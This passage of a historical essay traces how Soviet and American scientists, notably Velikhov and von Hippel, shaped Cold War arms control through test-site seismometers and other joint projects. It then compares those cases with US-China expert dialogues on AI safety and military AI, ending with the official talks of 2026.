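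The instruments recorded higher frequencies than seismologists normally use to study earthquakes. Opponents of a test ban had warned that the Soviets could wait for an earthquake to hide a test, but a distant earthquake produces mainly slow vibrations. On 14 September 1979, a seismic array in Norway recorded an earthquake near the Aleutian Islands together with a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The explosion had only a few per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The earthquake hid the explosion's signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (vibrations per second), but it was much weaker between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, where the signal was distinct.

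That recording was made about 4,000 kilometres away, seven years before the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan. Nearby stations could detect smaller explosions, but Western governments could already detect most tests of any military importance, so the new stations mattered more politically than technically.

The scientists did help with one technical dispute. The Reagan administration had accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had agreed in 1974. The scientists set off chemical explosions near both test sites to measure how well the ground carried seismic waves. Velikhov's article in *Physics Today* (1989) includes a recording, made 650 kilometres away, of a 10-ton explosion. The rock around Semipalatinsk carried the waves much better than the ground in Nevada, which Velikhov compared to a children's sandbox. A Soviet test therefore looked larger to American analysts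 than an equal explosion in Nevada.

In July 1986 Velikhov also held an international scientists' meeting in Moscow, partly to show the Soviet leadership that the world had noticed the moratorium. The seismologists brought their first recordings, which showed earthquakes but no tests, and von Hippel explained the Norwegian seismogram to Gorbachev. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control* that Gorbachev's reply to the scientists appeared to drop his condition that Washington join the moratorium before he would extend it. He announced the extension on 18 August.

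The Soviets were less open once they resumed testing. Von Hippel said in 1995 that the seismometers were turned off during every test, so the stations could confirm the pause in testing in 1986 but could not measure the later tests.

### The Politburo's objections

Participants agree that the Americans were already in Kazakhstan when the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest body, said it disliked the project. They disagree about Gorbachev's reaction. Von Hippel says Velikhov told him that after the meeting Gorbachev suggested stopping, and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

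Velikhov gave Spencer a different account in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*. He recalled discussing the idea with Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeev before he went to Copenhagen. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, had promised to support it, but at the Politburo meeting people asked for more discussion and study. Some wanted the Americans to open their own test site first. The defence ministry considered the stations far too close to the site and spoke of "high treason". When the others had left, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to do. Gorbachev gave no clear answer, which Velikhov took as freedom to continue.

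The second version seems more likely, since it is less dramatic and comes directly from the man who was there, though he gave it eleven years later. In either version, the project survived because one leader was willing to tolerate it, as Evangelista's theory would predict, and because the Americans had come so quickly.

This is the strongest case in this history of experts bringing about something that probably would not have happened without them. Gorbachev was already willing to consider inspections. In December 1985 he had offered to open the test sites if Reagan joined the moratorium, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*. But without Velikhov and the NRDC, it is hard to see who would have brought American instruments to Kazakhstan while the United States was still testing.

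### Congress and the test ban

Christopher Paine, an aide to Representative Edward Markey, had attended the Moscow workshop. He recalled in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that he set up a display about the Kazakhstan stations in the lobby House members crossed on their way to vote. On 8 August 1986 Markey held up the first seismogram on the House floor. The House then voted for a one-year moratorium on American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviets kept to their own moratorium.

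Cochran said in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that a briefing on the project had changed the minds of a few moderate Democrats, which is plausible because verification had long been one of the main objections to a test ban. The House had already passed a non-binding resolution urging Reagan to resume test ban talks in February 1986, before anyone had shipped a seismometer, so von Hippel overstated when he said in the same conversation that Congress had lost interest in the subject after 1963. The project probably helped turn a majority for test ban talks into one for stopping the tests.

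Reagan never joined the moratorium, and it took six years to find enough Senate votes for an American one. In 1992 three senators attached a moratorium to a spending bill. Their measure allowed up to 15 more tests, for safety and reliability, and ended American testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill in October, shortly before an election. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists took part in a meeting with the Energy Department and its weapons laboratories, after which the energy secretary decided that the 15 tests were unnecessary. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It has not entered into force, because the United States and eight other required countries have not ratified it. Still, only North Korea has openly tested since 1998.

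The network deserves less credit for these later results than for the vote in 1986. By October 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Moscow had not tested for two years. A mass movement in Kazakhstan had protested against the Semipalatinsk test site. American legislators had much less reason to want new warheads. But the seismologists had weakened an argument against a ban, and some people from the network, such as Paine and von Hippel, were still working on the issue when the political conditions changed.

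### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Black Sea experiment

Velikhov used similar visits to open other secret sites. In September 1987 he took Cochran, three members of Congress and several journalists to a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar that watches the interior could help guide interceptors. The visitors saw that the building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, and the spacing of the receivers showed that the radar's wavelength was too long to guide interceptors. They concluded that it was an early-warning radar built where the treaty did not allow one.

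Two years later Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to tear down the radar. Velikhov thought this was a mistake. He told Spencer that Moscow should have used the visitors' findings to argue that the radar broke the treaty only formally. The demolition is therefore hard to credit to the visit, although the visit did undermine the more serious American accusation.

The Black Sea experiment began with a scientist's mistake, and it shows that in a centralised state a trusted adviser's errors can become policy as quickly as his good ideas. Gorbachev wanted the treaty on long-range weapons to cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but the Americans objected that nobody could tell them from conventional ones. The director of a Soviet institute told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from miles away, because their neutrons would turn argon in the air into a radioactive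 form that gives off gamma rays. Velikhov passed this on to Gorbachev without checking it, and Gorbachev announced a breakthrough. According to Sagdeev, weapons scientists wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but officials kept the letter from him.

Sagdeev and von Hippel then started a joint study of what detectors could do. On 5 July 1989, Soviet and American scientists tested several on a real warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. A Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter worked from up to 70 metres away. The American gamma-ray detector had to be very close to the warhead, and the argon method failed. The 1991 treaty still contained no verified limit on these missiles. Later that year, both presidents withdrew them from ships without any verification.

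### The troop cuts of December 1988

Some West European analysts in the 1980s favoured "non-offensive defence", meaning armies equipped to stop an invasion but not to launch one. Three of them, Anders Boserup, Robert Neild and Albrecht von Müller, presented the idea at Velikhov's Moscow forum in February 1987. In October they and von Hippel wrote to Gorbachev, proposing that both alliances cut their tanks, strike aircraft and long-range artillery to equal levels, well below what the weaker side already had. Gorbachev answered a month later that this was "very close to our understanding of the problem". In September 1988 an American group suggested that he begin by withdrawing 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In December he told the United Nations that he would withdraw 5,000, along with 50,000 troops.

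By von Hippel's own account, his influence was less direct than the sequence of events suggests. Kokoshin, of the Committee of Soviet Scientists, already supported the idea and had helped von Hippel write the passage about it in his speech to Gorbachev at the forum. Kokoshin later showed von Hippel lines that he had put into one of Gorbachev's speeches. Von Hippel felt that Soviet reformers were using Westerners to get ideas into the system, because a foreigner's opinion carried more weight than their own. He suspected that Kokoshin had originally picked up the idea from the West Europeans. If so, the network supplied both the idea and the endorsement, but Moscow made the decision to cut five times as many tanks as the Americans had suggested.

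### The participants as witnesses

Much of this history comes from a small group of friends. Von Hippel contributed to the accounts published in 2019, 2025 and September 2026, and to *An appreciation* of Velikhov (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Agreement among these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses would be.

They also contain mistakes. In one place, the 2026 account puts the Moscow workshop in May 1985, a year early. A footnote that von Hippel supplied for Velikhov's interview dates Gorbachev's moratorium to 1983. Von Hippel has described the 1979 explosion in Kazakhstan both as a small nuclear test and as 500 tons of chemical explosive. These mistakes don't change the story much, but they are a reason to be careful with details that rest on memory alone, such as who said what after a Politburo meeting.

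The participants are also unsure who first thought of monitoring the test site. Cochran had wanted to expose unannounced American tests in Nevada, and he added the Soviet site because funders would have thought a plan covering only Nevada was one-sided. He says he pitched the plan to Kokoshin at a conference in Virginia. Von Hippel said in 1995 that his Princeton colleague Robert Socolow had probably proposed the idea first, and in 2025 that Kokoshin had perhaps passed Cochran's plan to Velikhov. Several people may well have had the idea separately, and it was apparently harder to find someone who could get the Politburo to approve a good idea than to find the idea itself.

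*Unarmed Forces* is only a partly independent check on these memories, because Evangelista interviewed some of the same people and thanks Paine for comments on his 1995 article. The 2026 account also cites the book. The best independent evidence is in documents from the time, including newspaper reports, the *Congressional Record* and the seismologists' 1987 scientific paper.

On 11 February 1987 von Hippel and Jeremy Stone visited Andrei Sakharov at his Moscow apartment, where Stone repeated the advice on Star Wars that he had given in 1985. The apartment was bugged, and the head of the KGB sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it, mostly facts about the balance of forces. Evangelista later gave von Hippel a copy.

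## US-China expert dialogues on AI and the Cold War precedent

*Unarmed Forces* reached the debate on AI mostly at second hand. In 2022, researchers studying how private donors could reduce the risk of war between great powers drew on Evangelista's account of the ABM Treaty. They were drawn to unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogue, because foundations can fund them, and they saw clear parallels between the treaty and today's questions about military AI. They took their history largely from the book, so their favourable view of Track II dialogue is not independent evidence of its value.

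Few writers on AI seem to cite the book directly. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use Pugwash as their main precedent but rely on later historians, including Kraft and Sachse, Paul Rubinson and Gordon Barrett. They wanted advice on running a meeting more than proof that meetings change policy. For example, they learned from Rubinson that Cyrus Eaton's money damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States, where people thought him too friendly to communism, so they advise organisers to find non-partisan funders.

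Other writers rely on Pugwash's general reputation. In the *Noema* article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists to Pugwash. He credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. This list is close to the one Millionshchikov drew up in 1972 to justify his group's funding, and Evangelista's evidence supports only part of it.

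### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running of the main US-China dialogues on AI began at a conference in Beijing in July 2019. People from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. The first round took place that October. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that there had been 14 rounds by June 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre. The Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, supports the talks.

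Several participants described the talks in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public webinar. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, led the American delegation. The Chinese organisers draw on a pool of more than 20 experts. The talks cover national security, including how AI systems identify targets, whether their use complies with international law, and how an accident could start a war.

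Early on, each delegation wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought the memos were among its most useful products. A country that believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead has a reason to cut corners. The memos gave both delegations evidence against that belief.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, and deliberately left it unclear which country was at fault. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The delegations also compiled a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when the two sides discussed a term like "meaningful human control", they were also trying to find out why they understood it differently.

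They still disagree about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in every area. Ryan Hass of Brookings found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical that it would come soon, or at all. Dong attributed this partly to philosophy and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical applications.

The organisers' claims are mostly modest. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said the experts had come to understand and trust one another, but tension between the two governments had limited their progress. Xiao also said new sanctions made meetings harder. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing.

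### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The meetings that Gardels compared to Pugwash are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum organises. They began in England in October 2023 and bring together more computer scientists than security experts. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

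These scientists issue public statements, unlike the Brookings-Tsinghua group, which published nothing for its first few years. In Beijing in 2024 they proposed "red lines" that would bar AI developers from building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

Later that year, in Venice, they proposed ways to enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. For the most advanced systems, they would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the chance of harm is low. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. An international body would bring national safety authorities together. Special funds would pay for research on safety and verification,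 and eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

Gardels calls this the first consensus of leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge. The statement shows that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on a detailed text, but not that either government adopted any of it.

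### The 2024 nuclear statement

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement is the strongest candidate for a policy success by the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Kahl told the webinar that the experts had agreed on this principle in their talks and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

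Kahl's statement shows only that the experts agreed first. Washington hardly needed them, because the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons in its 2022 nuclear review, published while Kahl was its policy chief. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise. The dialogue may have helped persuade Beijing, but Chinese officials could also have heard the proposal directly from American officials.

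Sun Chenghao, another researcher at the Tsinghua centre, places the Lima agreement after an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. His essay in the 2026 collection describes Track II dialogue as a "supplementary channel", although he had good reason to credit it with more. Accepting the principle required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a computer to launch its missiles. The talks probably made the idea familiar to some Chinese advisers. But the case that they made a difference to the agreement is weaker than for the ABM Treaty, where the Americans at least saw an influential Soviet scientist change his mind.

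### Official talks since May 2026

The Geneva meeting went badly. Singer wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation.

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reported that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no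 major breakthroughs.

The two governments use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese text that refers to an "AI Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government has said publicly who will staff the warning channel or what should happen after an alert.

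On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is much broader than the 2024 statement, but this is one American official's summary. The new dialogue was due to meet again in November, and it is unclear whether it did. The presidents plan to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

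Experts had proposed several of these steps beforehand. The Venice statement called for incident reporting. In an essay written before the May summit, Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. But Singer and others outside the two dialogues also recommended talks on testing, so the resemblance alone doesn't show whose advice mattered.

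### Five conditions for influence

The Cold War cases suggest that experts need five things to change policy: access to leaders, enough freedom to speak as individuals, a specific idea, a policy window and a way to verify compliance.

| Condition | Missile defence, 1964–72 | Soviet test site, 1985–86 | Brookings-Tsinghua | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Senior academicians could reach Brezhnev and Kosygin | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Former officials took part; access to Xi and Trump unclear | Eminent scientists took part; access unclear |
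| Freedom to speak | Little at conferences, more in small meetings | Velikhov went ahead with half a blessing | Private meetings and war games | Enough to sign joint public statements |
| Specific idea | Limit missile defences | Put seismometers near the site | Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | Red lines and safety cases |
| Policy window | Arms talks from 1969 | Gorbachev's moratorium | Official talks in 2024 and 2026 | The same |
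| Verification | Mainly satellites | Seismometers | None for the nuclear pledge | Research proposed |

Because Xi has concentrated power, Evangelista's theory implies that access to him is the most important condition in China. One adviser whom Xi trusts would matter more than a large delegation. Fu Ying's career in the foreign ministry gave the Tsinghua centre a connection to officials, but it isn't clear that anyone in either dialogue has the direct access to Xi that Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

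China's history with Pugwash is less encouraging than the Soviet one. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference in 1957, but Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960 and returned only in 1985. State control of the delegation, which Barrett has studied, did not rule out influence, since Soviet scientists also worked for their government and could still report what they heard. But a government that controls its delegation can also keep it at home, and Western scientists had no Chinese colleagues to persuade at Pugwash for about 25 years.

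Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in AI dialogues to have closer ties to their government than the Americans do. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, develops advanced models with money from the central and city governments. These ties may limit what participants can say and make it harder to tell a personal opinion from an official message. They may also help an argument reach people with power, which is useful if the purpose is to change policy.

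In the United States, the harder part should be getting a policy carried out. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass helped run Xi's state visit under Barack Obama. They know how Washington works, but they may have little access to Trump. Departments also disagree, and Bessent has spoken of differences with the commerce secretary over restrictions on AI chips. But Trump has dealt with Xi directly on the official dialogue, so American policy looks more centralised than Evangelista's theory assumes. An agreement reached this way could come quickly, but another president could drop it just as fast.

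The policy window seems only partly open. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and both governments worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Singer also thinks China now takes extreme risks more seriously. He points to tests by the Shanghai AI Lab whose results resembled those of the American company Anthropic, according to an Anthropic co-founder. But in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

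The AI talks differ most from the Cold War cases on verification. Seismometers could detect a nuclear test from far away, but nobody can check from a distance whether a general or a program chose a target, or whether a company has trained a dangerous model. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told the webinar that rules for cyberspace had suffered because governments could not verify one another's behaviour and ended up trading accusations. The scientists in Venice suggested independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. These would usually require access to a company's computers, which no private group could arrange the way the NRDC arranged its stations in Kazakhstan.

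### Companies, leaks and concessions

Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, but private companies build most advanced AI. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, made this point in the Brookings podcast. A scientist who persuades a president may therefore not have persuaded the people who train the models. Singer proposes involving the companies, which know their systems best, while remembering that they have their own interests. There is already some overlap, since Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The objection is strong for limits on developing AI but much weaker for military uses, because governments still decide how their armed forces use the technology.

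Another worry is that talks will help a rival build better AI. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish between spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. Many safety methods also make a system more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both easier to control and a better product. Revealing capabilities could show a rival where to attack, though formal models give conflicting results on whether it would make an AI race more dangerous.

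Guest and Williams propose that experts choose subjects with little risk of leaking sensitive information, such as how companies assess risks before releasing a model, which dangers need international rules, and how to detect when a system is behaving abnormally. Singer would similarly allow discussion of how to organise safety tests but not of specialised biological knowledge. This is sensible advice for early meetings, but verification requires each country to reveal something about its systems. Guest and Williams do not try to settle how much secrecy is worth giving up for more safety. They also do not discuss the risk that spies will target attendees.

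Guest and colleagues also suggest avoiding military subjects, because participants tend to see national security as a contest that one country must lose. But the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue did discuss military subjects, and its clearest point of agreement was about nuclear weapons. A shared fear of accidental war may be a better basis for talks than this advice implies.

The third objection is that Beijing will demand concessions in exchange for talking. Guest and Williams acknowledge that American policymakers sometimes complain of this, and the Chinese delegation's interest in export controls at Geneva gives the complaint some support. Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety". Holding the new talks alongside trade negotiations makes such an exchange easier to propose, but Washington has made no obvious concessions for them so far. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions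 three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent still reached an agreement on military AI.

Private experts have no chips to trade, and Edelman argued that governments can deny responsibility for what these experts say. Former American officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) say that official talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can presumably learn about the United States in the same way.

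Guest and colleagues warn that critics at home could accuse participants of helping an adversary, or that officials could resent private citizens who seem to be conducting foreign policy. In the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.
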